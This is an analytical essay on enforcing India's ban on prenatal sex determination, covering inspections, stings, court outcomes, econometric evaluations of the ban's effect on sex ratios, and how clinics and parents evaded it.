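A doctor's beliefs about the odds of being caught matter more than the odds themselves. *Addressing Gender-Biased Sex Selection in Haryana, India* (Jejeebhoy, Acharya and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,101 married women with at least two children in two Haryana districts, Kurukshetra and Sonipat. In each district, 41 or 42 per cent had heard of a doctor facing prosecution or a clinic closing for revealing the sex of a fetus, and between 21 and 26 per cent had heard of raids. The researchers call this relatively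 few, but it seems like a lot when there is only one case in thousands of tests. It suggests that one raid can worry many more people than the doctor it catches. However, the survey did not cover doctors, and Haryana prosecutes far more than most states.

### Why nobody complains

Police learn of most burglaries because the victim calls them. Prenatal sex determination is less likely to be reported because the one harmed has not been born and everyone else in the room wants the test.

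In Sonipat 23 per cent of the women in the survey said that they or someone they knew had been told the sex of a fetus, and in Kurukshetra 16 per cent did. Perhaps one woman in five could therefore have reported an offence, but she would have had to expose herself, her husband or a friend. The doctors, health workers and officials interviewed said that in practice the authorities did not prosecute the women and families who asked for tests. That spares women whose relatives pressed them into it, but it also means that a family risks little by asking.

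Without complaints to act on, inspectors have to search for offences themselves, and the evidence they can find is paperwork. According to Medical Dialogues' *Anupriya Patel, MOS, Health on PC-PNDT act*, states had at one point carried out 297,651 inspections and filed 2,352 court cases, or about one case for every 127 inspections. Maharashtra accounted for nearly half of the inspections.

The inspector and the suspect are often both doctors. In Ramesh's case, Shrivastava notes, the authority was the Civil Surgeon, the district's senior government doctor. A physician can recognize a suspicious record, but may also have trained with the accused or refer patients to the same clinic. Interviewees in Haryana said that political leaders and other influential people stepped in to protect certain providers, that enforcement officers were poorly trained, and that health departments had to enforce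 the ban on top of their other duties. These are the impressions of people close to the system, and nobody has measured how many cases such interference stops. In 2023 the health minister appealed to doctors to identify the "black sheep" among them, which suggests that they were not doing so unprompted.

### How cases end in court

Maharashtra has the clearest data on what happens to cases after officials file them. *Maharashtra Files 625 PCPNDT Cases Since 2001, Secures 127 Convictions* (Srivastava, 2026) reports the outcome of every prosecution there from January 2001 to February 2025.

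| Type of case | Filed | Convicted | Acquitted | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or improper records | 451 | 86 | 262 | 100 |
| Clinic without registration | 57 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Decoy operation | 46 | 12 | 26 | 8 |
| Illegal advertisement | 36 | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| Other | 35 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

(Officials withdrew three of the records cases.)

Courts convicted in 27 per cent of the cases that ended. Nearly three-quarters of all cases were about defective records, and about three in four of those failed, even though the law presumes guilt from a defective form. Judges evidently let many doctors rebut the presumption, or found that officials had not proved the defect. Prosecutors did best against unregistered clinics, winning 20 of 37 cases. The lack of a registration certificate is the simplest offence to prove.

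About a third of decoy cases ended in conviction, which is surprisingly low for an operation designed to produce a witness. One reason is that witnesses "turn hostile", the Indian term for abandoning an earlier statement in court. Both women in the Gurugram sting did this, according to the radiologist's lawyer. When a trial starts years after a raid, witnesses have a long time to lose interest or come under pressure from the defendant's friends.

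The Supreme Court has tried to speed up cases under the Act. On 4 March 2013 it told courts across the country to take steps to clear their pending cases, the Ministry of Law and Justice reported to Parliament. In November 2016 it told them to finish pending cases within six months, according to a Delhi Courts circular. In March 2020, two-thirds of all the cases ever filed were still pending.

The state can appeal an acquittal, but it had done so only 90 times by March 2023, according to Business Standard's *425 court cases registered in last 3 years under PCPNDT Act*. Maharashtra's courts alone have acquitted defendants in 332 cases.

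### Stings, rewards and sealed machines

The offence otherwise has no complainant, so officials send a pregnant volunteer to the clinic as a decoy. If the doctor reveals the sex, she signals to the officials, who search the clinic for the marked notes she paid with. The state then has a witness, the money and a scan that is usually missing from the clinic's records.

Decoy operations are slow and awkward. Each needs a woman at the right stage of pregnancy who is willing to undergo a scan, deceive a doctor and testify later. They also catch only doctors who will sell a sex test to a stranger, so those who accept patients only through a trusted middleman are much harder to reach.

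Informer schemes pay people to report clinics that sell sex-determination tests. Without a reward, a nurse, driver or neighbour who knows of such a clinic has no reason to report it. The Ministry listed payments to community informers among its measures in 2020, and in 2023 the health minister praised Haryana, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu for combining them with stings. Rewards could also attract false tips, which is a reason to check tips with a decoy before sealing a clinic.

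Haryana and Rajasthan differ from Maharashtra mainly in what they look for. Maharashtra carried out 145,918 inspections, about six times Haryana's 24,626, but took 24 years to accumulate 46 decoy cases. Haryana registered 64 cases of disclosure in 2025 alone. By the time of the inspection count, Rajasthan had filed 634 cases and won 137 convictions, over a quarter of the country's cases and over a third of its convictions. It later won three convictions in three years, so its success may have been hard to sustain, or the courts may not have kept up with the cases officials filed.

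The quickest sanction is to seal the machine, which officials can do without going to court. Officials across India had sealed 2,007 machines by the end of 2017 and 3,521 by March 2023. Gujarat has used this power heavily. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat seals 974 sonography machines in two years over illegal sex determination* (2026) reports 75 sting operations and nearly 20 court cases over the same period, or about 50 sealed machines for every prosecution. It is hard to see why so few doctors went to court if officials had good evidence that all those clinics were selling tests. If officials lacked that evidence, many clinics lost a machine on suspicion or because of problems with their records.

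Gujarat's prosecutions also vary sharply from year to year, with four cases registered for disclosing fetal sex in 2023, nineteen in 2024 and five in 2025. Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat*, warns that low official counts don't prove that little is happening, since they measure what officials record. The same caution applies to the jump in 2024, which is more likely due to increased inspection than to a fivefold increase in illegal tests.

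### The courts narrow the field of investigators

Police have sometimes done this work instead of health officials. In July 2026, police in Jabalpur, Madhya Pradesh, opened a case against two doctors and a nurse after learning of illegal tests at two diagnostic centres and the abortions that followed, according to Navabharat's *भ्रूण-गर्भपात परीक्षण* (2026). Open Magazine reports that High Courts disagreed about whether the police could do this, and that the Uttar Pradesh government appealed against a 2024 Allahabad High Court decision on the question.

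The Supreme Court ruled against the police on this question on 20 August 2026. The judges reasoned that these matters are technical and may need medical knowledge and sensitivity, and left the police a "supplementary role", Business Standard reports. The police may still investigate separate crimes that come to light, so in a case like Jabalpur's, they could presumably pursue an unlawful abortion but not the test that led to it.

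The ruling clarifies who may investigate doctors and reduces the risk that an officer who cannot read Form F will arrest someone over an abbreviation. But it leaves investigations entirely to health officials, whose closeness to doctors and lack of training already help to explain why there are so few cases. Tracing a middleman's phone calls and payments is ordinary police work, so enforcement will depend heavily on how readily health officials ask the police for help.

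The Pioneer's *Strict enforcement of PCPNDT Act needed* (2026) reported that in June 2026 two Supreme Court judges called strict enforcement essential until attitudes to daughters change. In November a different bench closed the Voluntary Health Association of Punjab's petition, the case in which the Court had issued both its orders to clear the backlog. The amendments that Anjum gives as the reason for the closure can tighten the rules for clinics but do not provide the inspectors, witnesses and court time that prosecutions need. Campaigners who want the Court to press the states to provide these will have to bring a new petition.

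## Did the ban reduce sex selection?

The first census after the Act took effect made the law look like a failure. The child sex ratio, the number of girls for every 1,000 boys under seven, was 927 in 2001, down from 945 in 1991. By 2011 it was about 918 (many studies still use an early figure of 914). The ratio fell by 17 points in the 1980s, before any national ban, by 18 in the 1990s and by 9 in the 2000s, based on Nandi and Deolalikar's figures for earlier years. In 2011 the home secretary, G. K. Pillai, said that 40 years of measures had had no impact on the ratio.

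India has not completed a census since then, so the evidence for later years comes from three sources on the sex ratio at birth. The figures below are girls per 1,000 boys, and without sex selection the ratio would be about 950.

| Source | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample Registration System | 896 (2015–17) | 918 (2022–24) |
| Civil registration | 928 (2023) | 917 (2024) |
| National Family Health Survey | 919 (2015–16) | 929 (2019–21) |

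The sources give different figures because they count different births. Government enumerators for the Sample Registration System record births in a fixed sample of villages and city blocks, and statisticians pool three years of data to reduce random variation. Civil registration covers every birth that a hospital or family reports. Interviewers for the National Family Health Survey ask women about the children they have had in the past five years, so the 2019–21 figure describes births from about 2015 onwards.

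The sources also have different kinds of error. A survey that records 200,000 births has a margin of error of about eight girls per 1,000 boys, so chance could produce a ten-point rise between two rounds. With 25 million births a year, chance moves the civil registration ratio by less than one point, so it cannot explain the 11-point drop between 2023 and 2024. Either parents suddenly selected much more often, or the mix of registered births changed. The second seems likelier, because the ratios in the other sources changed slowly.

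Estimates of Maharashtra's sex ratio at birth vary by source. NDTV reports that the Sample Registration System recorded 899 girls born per 1,000 boys for 2022–24, up from 876 in 2018–20. Months earlier, the state's health minister had cited 907 for 2023 and 912 for 2024 and credited effective enforcement of the Act. Both sets of figures are rising, but at 899 Maharashtra is among the five lowest of the larger states, although it has had a ban for longer than any other state.

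### Why the trend cannot settle the question

A rise or fall in the ratio does not prove that the Act worked or failed, because nobody can observe what the ratio would have been without it. Two changes in the 1990s would probably have pushed the ratio down anyway.

Dasgupta and Sharma note that ultrasound became much easier to find after 1995, when India opened its markets to imports. The Act took effect in January 1996, so officials began to enforce it just as the technology was spreading fastest.

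The other was smaller families. A couple who plan five children will very probably have a son without any test, while a couple who plan two have about a one-in-four chance of having no son. *Is sex ratio at birth an appropriate measure of prenatal sex selection?* (Dubuc and Sivia, 2018) also models a purely arithmetical effect of smaller families. Suppose the parents in a district have 10,000 babies and use selective abortion to replace 200 girls with boys, which leaves 877 girls per 1,000 boys. Later, with smaller families, they have 5,000 babies and replace only 120 girls. Selection has fallen by 40 per cent, but the ratio has dropped to 863 because the selection is spread over fewer births.

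Several studies that found no effect compare only the years before and after the Act. Subramanian and Selvaraj, whose work Nandi and Deolalikar summarise, used five rounds of a national household survey and found no significant change in the odds that a baby was a boy. *Missing Girls in India* (Sahni, Verma and colleagues, 2008) counted births in a Delhi hospital and found 855 girls per 1,000 boys in the decade before the Act and 865 in 2005. It concluded that the Act had had little impact, but the 2005 figure is based on so few births that its margin of error is about 50 girls per 1,000 boys either way. Even a precise finding of no change would not show that the Act did nothing, because the Act may have held the ratio steady while cheap ultrasound was pushing it down.

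### Maharashtra as the yardstick

To tell these apart, a researcher needs a place where the law did not change in the 1990s. Nandi and Deolalikar used Maharashtra, where the 1988 ban was already in force. The national Act closely resembled the state's own, so they assumed that 1996 changed nothing there. In the neighbouring states the ban was new. If the ratio would otherwise have moved in parallel on both sides of the border, any difference in how it changed between 1991 and 2001 is the effect of the Act. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change over time from another.

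They matched more than half a million villages and about 1,500 towns across the two censuses. For each village they estimated:

change in child sex ratio = λ + τ × (1 if the Act was new there, 0 in Maharashtra) + effects of other local changes + error

Here λ is the change common to all villages, and τ is the effect of the Act in girls per 1,000 boys. Because the equation includes only changes, anything permanent about a village, such as its language or customs, cancels out. The other local changes include population, literacy, caste, farmland, irrigation, schools, clinics, roads and electricity.

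The basic calculation needs no software. One of the samples consists of villages in the districts along Maharashtra's border, excluding the sub-districts that touch the border.

| Villages | 1991 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra (ban since 1988) | 965.1 | 938.5 | −26.6 |
| Neighbouring states (ban since 1996) | 989.0 | 982.2 | −6.8 |

If the sex ratio in the neighbouring villages had followed Maharashtra's, it would have fallen by 26.6 points, to 962.4. It was actually 982.2, or 19.8 points higher. The full equation, which accounts for other local changes, gives 19.9, so those changes hardly affect the estimate. The result is only weakly significant, because chance would produce a gap this large between 5 and 10 per cent of the time if the Act had no effect.

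In their wider rural samples, the estimates range from 13.7 to 26.4 points, all significant at the 5 per cent level. For towns, they found a significant gain, of 13.9 points, only when they included the whole country. The ratio had still fallen almost everywhere, but they claim it would have fallen further without the Act.

Nandi and Deolalikar also converted the smallest of these rural estimates, a gain of 13.7 girls per 1,000 boys, into at least 106,000 additional girls. They estimated about 81,500 in rural areas and 24,500 in towns, which have about 0.3 children for every rural child. This total is hard to reconcile with the estimate behind it, because a gain of that size produces 106,000 girls only if there are about 7.7 million boys. The 2001 census counted roughly 78 million boys under seven outside Maharashtra, which would imply about a million additional girls. They call their total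 conservative, but they do not explain the tenfold difference.

### One state on one side of the scale

The sample has hundreds of thousands of villages, but the law differed between states, so the relevant sample size is the number of states. There are six in the regional comparison and 19 in the national one. Nandi and Deolalikar grouped their errors by state and used the wild bootstrap, a simulation method designed for small numbers of groups. But because Maharashtra is the only state on its side of both comparisons, no such correction can show how far it would have diverged from its neighbours for reasons unrelated to the law.

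The method is also reliable only if sex ratios on the two sides would have moved in parallel without the Act. Nandi and Deolalikar plotted census ratios back to 1971 and yearly ratios from household surveys, and conceded that the evidence was "not fully conclusive". The yearly ratios fluctuate, partly because the samples are small and mothers misremember.

A more basic problem is that the new ban looks effective because Maharashtra, which already had a ban, did so badly. Across all its villages, Maharashtra lost 28.4 points in the decade, while the neighbouring states lost 7.5 and the rest of the major states 8.8. The four numbers in the table fit two explanations. The favourable one is that a ban gives a one-off lift, which Maharashtra had already received by 1991, and that it then followed the steep decline every state would have suffered without a new ban. The unfavourable one is that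 neither ban achieved much, and Maharashtra fell faster because it was richer and more urban and its clinics acquired scanners sooner.

Evidence on Maharashtra's own ban could help to decide between them. If the 1988 law worked, the state's trend should change at about that time. Nandi and Deolalikar found such a change in survey data on children's ages. *Banning of fetal sex determination and changes in sex ratio in India* (Ahankari, Myles and colleagues, 2015) did not find one in the state's registered births. Its statistical procedure for locating changes in the trend identified only one, in 2004. Converted to the Indian measure, the ratio fell from about 900 girls per 1,000 boys in 1980 to 808 in 2003, continuing to fall after both the 1988 ban and the national Act, and then rose to 861 by 2011. The 1980 ratio suggests that many families were not registering daughters, since few parents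 had access to a test then. But this could hide a real improvement after 1988 only if girls had become even less likely to be registered, relative to boys, at about the same time.

*Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?* (Das Gupta, 2017) describes a 2016 conference paper by Bhattacharjee which also concluded that the earlier ban had little impact. That would count against the favourable reading, because it is hard to see why a law that did little in Maharashtra in 1988 would raise the ratio in neighbouring states by 20 points when enacted in nearly the same words in 1996. The states might have enforced the law differently, but in 2001 the Supreme Court found that they were mostly not implementing it.

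Ahankari and colleagues suggest that the turn in 2004 may be due to the 2003 amendments. The amendments fall within the 95 per cent range for the turning point, 2002 to 2006. But they applied almost everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected state to compare with, and a weakening preference for sons could have produced the same turn.

The villages closest to the border are the most alike, so they should offer the fairest comparison. Nandi and Deolalikar found no significant effect there, with estimates of 9.2 and 13.1 points depending on which local conditions they included. Their explanation is that couples in Maharashtra could cross into the next state for a test until 1996, so the old ban would have had little force near the border and the national Act would have helped both sides equally. This is plausible, but the lack of a significant effect near the border could also mean that the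 larger gaps further inland came from differences between the states.

Punjab, Haryana, Rajasthan and Gujarat also passed bans before the national Act, so the national ban was not strictly new there. But Nandi and Deolalikar found no evidence that these states had enforced their bans, and their results held when they excluded these states.

### Families whose first child was a girl

Another approach is to look within states at the families with the strongest reason to break the law, those whose first child is a girl. Few Indian parents select for sex in a first pregnancy, so the first child's sex is close to random. But parents with a daughter are much more likely than parents with a son to seek a test in the next pregnancy. If the Act worked, it should have raised the number of girls mainly among the younger siblings of firstborn girls.

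Rastogi and Sharma (2022), in *Unwanted daughters*, applied this idea to 332,686 second and later births between 1989 and 2002, which mothers reported in the National Family Health Survey of 2015–16. They left out 1996 because many of that year's babies were conceived before the ban. They compared births before and after the Act, in states where it was new and states where it was not, and in families whose first child was a girl and families whose first child was a boy. Their comparison states were Maharashtra, which had a ban throughout the period, and Jammu and Kashmir, which the national Act did not cover and which had no ban until it passed its own law in 2002. They first checked whether the Act had changed the sex of first children, and found that it had not.

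After the Act, the chance that a later baby was a girl rose by 2.5 percentage points more in families with a firstborn girl than in families with a firstborn boy. With a bootstrap correction for the small number of comparison states, a difference this large would arise by chance 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The 2.5 points combines a rise of 1.5 points in families with a firstborn girl and a fall of 1.0 point in families with a firstborn boy, so it is not the gain in girls. The fall was not statistically significant, and there is no obvious reason a ban would cause it. Across all second and later births, the gain was only 0.3 points, which was also not significant.

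One percentage point in the share of girls equals about 37 girls per 1,000 boys, so 0.3 of a point is about 11, close to the low end of Nandi and Deolalikar's range. But the margin of error runs from a loss of about 20 girls per 1,000 boys to a gain of about 40, so the data are consistent with the law having helped or not.

Rastogi and Sharma's design controls for anything that affects all families in a state alike, such as better registration of daughters, but not for the spread of ultrasound. Scanners matter most to parents who already have a girl, and these are also the parents the Act should affect. If clinics in Maharashtra acquired machines faster than clinics elsewhere, the result would look like a successful ban in the other states. Rastogi and Sharma say their estimates did not change when they dropped either comparison state, which makes this explanation less likely but does not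 rule it out.

The gains came from poorer and rural households. The difference between the two types of family was 6.7 percentage points in the poorest fifth, between 2.6 and 2.8 in the next two fifths, and zero in the richest two. The figure for the poorest fifth looks too large. Without any selection, girls are about 48.7 per cent of births, so the Act could have added 6.7 points only if girls would otherwise have made up no more than 42 per cent of these births, or about 724 girls per 1,000 boys. Rastogi and Sharma describe these households as less prone to selection than wealthy ones. Some of the gap presumably comes from the families with a firstborn boy or from noise. The contrast between rich and poor is more believable than any single one of these estimates, none of which is significant after the bootstrap correction.

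### Other evaluations

Nandi returned to the question in *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality* (2015), using mothers' birth histories from a 2002–04 survey. He found that the Act made a female birth more likely but did not generally change the death rate of infant girls relative to boys. Dasgupta and Sharma put the gain at 1 per cent in the odds of a girl, which, read literally, is about nine more girls per 1,000 boys. One Health Trust, a research institute, wrote cautiously in a 2014 summary that the Act "merely reduced the pace of sex-selection". The study adds better data on births, but it is not an independent check on the method because Maharashtra is again the only comparison state.

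Research abroad gives some idea of what to expect. Das Gupta, Nandi and two co-authors studied births to Asian parents in Illinois and Pennsylvania and found that the states' bans on sex-selective abortion had little impact. China's government tried far harder than India's to prevent sex selection. From the mid-2000s, family planning workers monitored women through their second pregnancies, and officials punished clinics and rewarded informers. Das Gupta reports that between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the ratio for second births fell from 152 boys per 100 girls to 130, but the ratio for first births, which officials did not monitor, rose, and the overall ratio stayed near 120.

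Cheng and Li (2026), in *Evaluating the impact on the sex ratio at birth*, studied the pilot bans that six Chinese provinces introduced between 1996 and 2001. Because the provinces started at different times, the researchers could make several comparisons instead of one. Using records from the 2010 census, they found significantly fewer excess boys among second and later births and no meaningful change among first births. They call the overall effect relatively modest. Unlike India's ban, the Chinese bans worked better among the better-off and the educated. Money may be less useful for getting round a ban where officials can monitor individual pregnancies.

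### How much of the gap did the Act close?

Nandi and Deolalikar estimate that the Act had raised the national ratio by between 13.7 and 23.3 points by 2001, depending on the version of their equation. The ratio that year was 927, still 23 to 43 points below the 950 to 970 they consider natural for young children. If these estimates are right, the shortfall would have been larger without the Act by the amount of the gain, and the Act prevented between a quarter and a half of it. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a law that hardly any state was enforcing.

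But their total of 106,000 girls comes to about 21,000 a year over the roughly five years of births that the Act could have affected. Bhalotra and Cochrane, two economists whom Rastogi and Sharma cite, estimate that Indian parents aborted as many as 480,000 female fetuses a year between 1995 and 2005. On those figures, the Act prevented about 4 per cent of sex-selective abortions.

The estimates based on births fall in between. A gain of 9 to 11 girls per 1,000 boys would mean that the Act prevented between a sixth and a third of the shortfall. This is probably the most reasonable guess for the early years, but the Act may have had no effect. Both estimates depend at least partly on Maharashtra, and the one from Rastogi and Sharma's full sample is not distinguishable from zero. None of these studies covers births after 2002, so they don't measure the effects of the tougher 2003 rules or the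 later stings and sealing of machines.

Even by the estimate most favorable to the ban, at least half of the shortfall of girls remained, and the improvement was largely among households that could not easily pay for an illegal test. Wealthier families, who select more often, seem to have continued much as before.

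## How did parents and clinics respond to the ban?

After 1996, clinics that still sold the tests had to hide them, and parents who still wanted a son had to find those clinics or another way to have one. Criminologists use the term displacement when a forbidden activity moves to another place, supplier, method or time, and the trade in India has moved in several of these ways. There is also evidence that some parents who could no longer avoid having a daughter spent less on her.

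Raids and newspaper investigations show how the sex-determination trade moved, but they do not measure how much of it moved. Officials find tests where they look, so a series of raids on farm buildings may reflect where their informers live as much as where the tests happen.

### Clinics, vans and cattle sheds

Some doctors kept selling sex tests in their clinics and gave the results in code. In the Baghpat district of Uttar Pradesh, a doctor told a pregnant woman to pray that her scan report would be in blue ink instead of red. The doctor then congratulated her and used the blue pen, which meant a boy. Her family had paid 25,000 rupees, Mishra and Jain report. In Maharashtra, another doctor wrote "100 per cent" on the hand of an activist posing as a patient, which also meant a boy. The Act bans these signals as well as spoken disclosure, but they give a witness less to testify to in court.

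Other clinics falsified patients' identities. Staff at an ultrasound clinic near Gurugram allegedly charged families from Delhi and nearby districts about 75,000 rupees each and registered the women under fake names, according to Suresh's *Gurugram* (2022). A Form F with a fake name can be complete and still not help an inspector find the woman. Ordinary hospitals are still being implicated too. In May 2025 a decoy led officials to one in Faridabad, and police opened a case against a doctor and three others, according to ThePrint's *Sex determination racket busted in Faridabad, doctor among four booked* (2025).

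Portable scanners let sellers offer illegal tests away from their clinics. In 2023 an agent in Jhunjhunu, a district of Rajasthan, offered a discounted test to a woman whose first child was a girl. The woman, a decoy working with a campaign group, agreed to pay 10,000 rupees. A radiologist scanned her in the back of a van in the desert, told her she was carrying a girl and offered an abortion on the spot. Police arrested him. Rajan Chaudhary, who runs the campaign group, found that the radiologist also had a registered centre in Jaipur, the state capital. He could keep spotless records for the registered machine while doing illegal tests with the second-hand one in the van. Sumathi BG, an activist in Bengaluru, told Mishra and Jain that licensed practitioners commonly keep a second, portable machine and rent it out.

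A basic machine costs about 200,000 rupees. An owner recovers that after eight tests at the Baghpat price or twenty at the desert price, before paying the agent and the driver. Sealing a machine therefore costs an illegal operator perhaps a few weeks' income. An honest clinic loses much more because all its lawful scans stop too.

The Act lets dealers sell scanners only to registered buyers, but some sellers ignore it. In 2025 Rajasthan's health department followed online offers of small foreign-made scanners for two months, then had an employee pose as a buyer. The seller took a train from West Bengal to deliver an unregistered machine in a Jaipur park, according to Medical Dialogues' *Illegal Sonography Machine Racket Selling for Rs 10 lakh busted in Jaipur* (2025). Such machines were selling for up to a million rupees, which presumably includes a premium for avoiding the paperwork.

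The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Proposed amendments to ensure disposal of equipment as per E-waste Rules, 2022* would require whoever supplies a registered clinic with a machine to make sure that it is scrapped properly once it is old or unused. This might shrink the stock of refurbished scanners, which cost 60 to 70 per cent less than new ones, but it would not affect smuggled machines.

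Portable machines also make it easier to run scans without a doctor. In November 2026, officials from three districts of Maharashtra exposed a scanning business in a farm's cattle shed, where an agent supplied the customers and one of the accused was a bogus doctor (Pudhari News' *Buldhana Illegal Sex Determination*). In another Maharashtra case, the number of accused had reached nineteen by the time police arrested a medicine shop owner and seized a scanner (Pudhari News' *Fetal Determination Case*). In Mandya, a district of Karnataka, operators set up portable machines in small sugar works among the cane fields. Police broke up one network in 2023, another appeared within months, and investigators uncovered more in 2025. Investigators never established where the scanning machine came from.

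Customers of an illegal business have nobody to complain to, and some agents exploit this by showing families a recorded video of a fetus on a laptop without examining the woman. Since the same network often sells abortions, it earns more by telling the family the fetus is a girl. Fake scans do not affect the sex ratio, because the abortions that follow end pregnancies with male and female fetuses alike, but a woman may undergo a dangerous operation on the basis of a made-up result.

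### Across the border

Haryana registers more cases over disclosing fetal sex than the rest of India combined, which gives its residents a reason to seek scans in other states. In June 2026, officials from Gurugram, in Haryana, followed a tip to Bijnor in Uttar Pradesh and caught a mediator and the person doing the scans. Pregnant women from the Gurugram area had been travelling there, according to the Tribune's *Gurugram health department busts illegal sex trafficking racket in UP* (2026).

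Nair, in *Karnataka*, describes a similar route in the south. In September 2026 a Facebook video led health officials in Karnataka's Bagalkot district to question a woman who already faced two cases over illegal medical practice. She said she had taken pregnant women to a village in Maharashtra for scans. Three officials drove about 120 kilometres with her, one posing as a pregnant woman and the others as her mother and sister-in-law. A man told them the scans took place at a farmhouse, and his mother allegedly asked for payment. The family then sent them to a house in another village, where they found people preparing a portable machine. The woman's trips with pregnant women allegedly also included abortions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Officials Bust Alleged Foetal Sex Determination Racket in Maharashtra* (2026).

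Sabu George, a veteran campaigner, told Mishra and Jain that couples cross state lines to avoid detection. He counts Maharashtra among the stricter states on scanner sales, yet the women from Karnataka were going there. Crossing a border probably helps even when the law is no weaker on the other side, because it takes the patient away from the officials who might notice her. The cattle shed raid needed a joint team from three districts, and in Karnataka the officials had to travel themselves.

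Rastogi and Sharma looked for signs of travel in their data on births. If families near Maharashtra or Jammu and Kashmir were crossing the border for tests, the ban should appear stronger further away, and it did. Their estimate of the ban's effect on families with a firstborn girl was 2.5 percentage points nationally, nearly 4 without the districts on those borders, and 9 to 10 without the border states altogether. They describe the results as unchanged, but the pattern fits travel. The numbers are hard to take literally, though, because the estimate for the border states alone was 2.9 points, and an average of 2.9 and 9 can't be 2.5.

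The Act bans Indian fertility clinics from choosing embryos by sex, but couples with enough money can go to the United States, where clinics may lawfully do so. Indian inspectors would find no evidence of the treatment, and only the boy's birth would appear in Indian figures.

### A tube of blood

In 1997, three years after Parliament passed the Act, researchers discovered that a pregnant woman's blood carries fragments of DNA from the fetus. Laboratories test these fragments mainly for extra chromosomes, such as the one that causes Down's syndrome, but fragments of a Y chromosome also show that the fetus is male. The test works from about the tenth week, so a couple could learn the sex and end the pregnancy before the twelfth week, after which officials check abortion records most closely.

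The woman also does not need to visit the laboratory. In the early 1980s doctors were flying amniotic fluid to Bombay, and blood is easier to draw and send.

The Parliament of India's *Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Regulation and Prevention of Misuse) Act, 1994* (1994) already covered the new test, because it counted analysis of a pregnant woman's blood as a prenatal test. A laboratory must therefore register, may look only for genetic disorders and may not reveal the sex. Officials brought cases against three laboratories that had taken blood for the test without permission, according to The Health Master's *3 Labs booked for Prenatal testing without permission*. The lawful test is easy to buy. MDRC India, a diagnostics company, offers it online for 16,500 rupees, less than the Baghpat family paid to have the sex signalled by ink colour, and includes a notice about the Act's rule on disclosure.

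Dasgupta and Sharma expect cheap blood tests to be harder to police than scans. Drawing the blood is surely harder to police, since anyone with a needle can do it, but analysing it needs costly equipment that few people could run from a van. A laboratory can also set its software to leave the sex chromosomes out of the report, while a doctor at a scanner often cannot help seeing the sex. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare has proposed extending its rules on selling scanners to any electronic equipment that could reveal the sex of a fetus, which would include sequencing machines.

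### China's second pregnancies

The best-measured case of displacement comes from China's monitoring of second pregnancies. The government piloted the campaign, called Care for Girls, in one county in each of 24 provinces in 2003 and expanded it nationwide in 2006. Das Gupta explains that it focused on second pregnancies because most couples who were allowed a second child already had a daughter, and because second births were only a quarter of the total, which kept the workload manageable. Private clinics that broke the ban faced fines and lost their equipment, doctors in public hospitals who broke it lost their jobs, and local officials were held accountable for poor results. A couple caught practicing sex selection could lose permission to try for another child.

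The sex ratio among second births fell from 152 boys per 100 girls to 130, but the overall ratio stayed near 120 because first births, where the ratio had been close to normal, became much more skewed. First births were nearly two-thirds of all births in 2010, so a smaller rise among them was enough to offset the fall among second births. If second births were still about a quarter of all births, a rise of eight or nine boys per 100 girls among first births would offset the fall of 22.

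Das Gupta concludes that parents were making sure of a son at the first birth to avoid the monitoring. Some of the change could instead have come from couples who now wanted only one child, since they would also have had more reason to select the first time. But Cheng and Li found no meaningful change in first births under the earlier provincial bans, which supports Das Gupta's reading. In India, first children were as likely to be girls after the ban as before, at least up to 2002, when Rastogi and Sharma's data end. Indian officials were not monitoring some pregnancies more closely than others, so couples had no reason to select earlier.

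### Girls after birth

Parents who do not want a daughter can discriminate against her after birth as well as before. Chinese legislators foresaw this, and one article of the 2002 population law prohibits both sex selection and the maltreatment of baby girls and their mothers. A ban could harm girls if parents spend less on daughters they did not want, or if they keep having children until they have a son, which divides the same income among more children.

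Rastogi and Sharma tested this with the schooling of 700,214 people born between 1989 and 2002. They found that the ban left girls 2.3 percentage points further behind boys in finishing grade 10, 3.5 in finishing grade 12 and 3.2 in entering university. Girls did not get less schooling, but boys became 5 to 8 points more likely to reach these levels relative to the comparison states, while girls became 2 to 4 points more likely, too little to distinguish from chance. After correction for the small number of comparison states, gaps this large would arise by chance 10 to 16 per cent of the time if the ban had no effect.

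The extra girls cannot explain a gap this size by themselves. On the most favourable reading of the birth data, the ban raised the share of girls by 2.5 points, so about one girl in twenty would owe her birth to it. Those girls would each have to be 46 points less likely to finish grade 10 to pull the average down by 2.3 points on their own. So either the ban changed how parents treated children in general, or something else contributed to the gap. Rastogi and Sharma favour the first explanation and suggest that parents concentrated money on sons, who had become relatively scarcer and more valued.

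The figures for boys are uncertain. After the ban, boys' chance of finishing grade 10 rose by 9.5 points compared with Maharashtra alone, but by 2.6 points compared with Jammu and Kashmir alone. The finding that the gap between boys and girls widened is stronger because it holds in both comparisons, though the gap at grade 12 was 4.5 points against Maharashtra and 2.0 against Jammu and Kashmir. One benefit for women was that they married later in the states with the new ban, probably because there were more women for each man.

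Dasgupta and Sharma compared the health of brothers and sisters born to the same mother before and after the ban. Relative to boys, girls' death rate rose by 17 or 18 per cent in the first month of life, by 13 to 15 per cent in the first year and by 10 to 12 per cent before the age of five. Among second and later children, girls also lost about a sixth of a standard deviation in height and weight for their age, and mothers breastfed them for slightly less time. Mothers also had fewer tetanus injections when they were pregnant with girls, which is odd because a working ban would have kept them from knowing the sex. Either many of them knew, or the estimates reflect something besides parents' choices.

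Nandi's *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality* had generally found no change in girls' infant deaths relative to boys', with a small rise only in some additional analyses. The findings differ partly because Nandi used one survey, from 2002–04, while Dasgupta and Sharma pooled four surveys and twenty years of births, which can reveal smaller effects.

The studies also make different comparisons. Nandi subtracted the change in Maharashtra, so any trend common to all of India cancels out. Dasgupta and Sharma's results hold even without their two comparison states, so they rest largely on comparing girls with boys before and after the ban. Falling death rates can distort that comparison because newborn boys are naturally frailer than girls. If 50 boys and 45 girls in every 1,000 die in their first month, girls have an advantage of five. If both rates halve,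 the advantage shrinks to 2.5, which looks like a loss for girls in absolute numbers although nobody treats them any worse. Dasgupta and Sharma did find evidence against this explanation, with no significant movement in the ten years before the ban and a jump in first-month deaths immediately after it.

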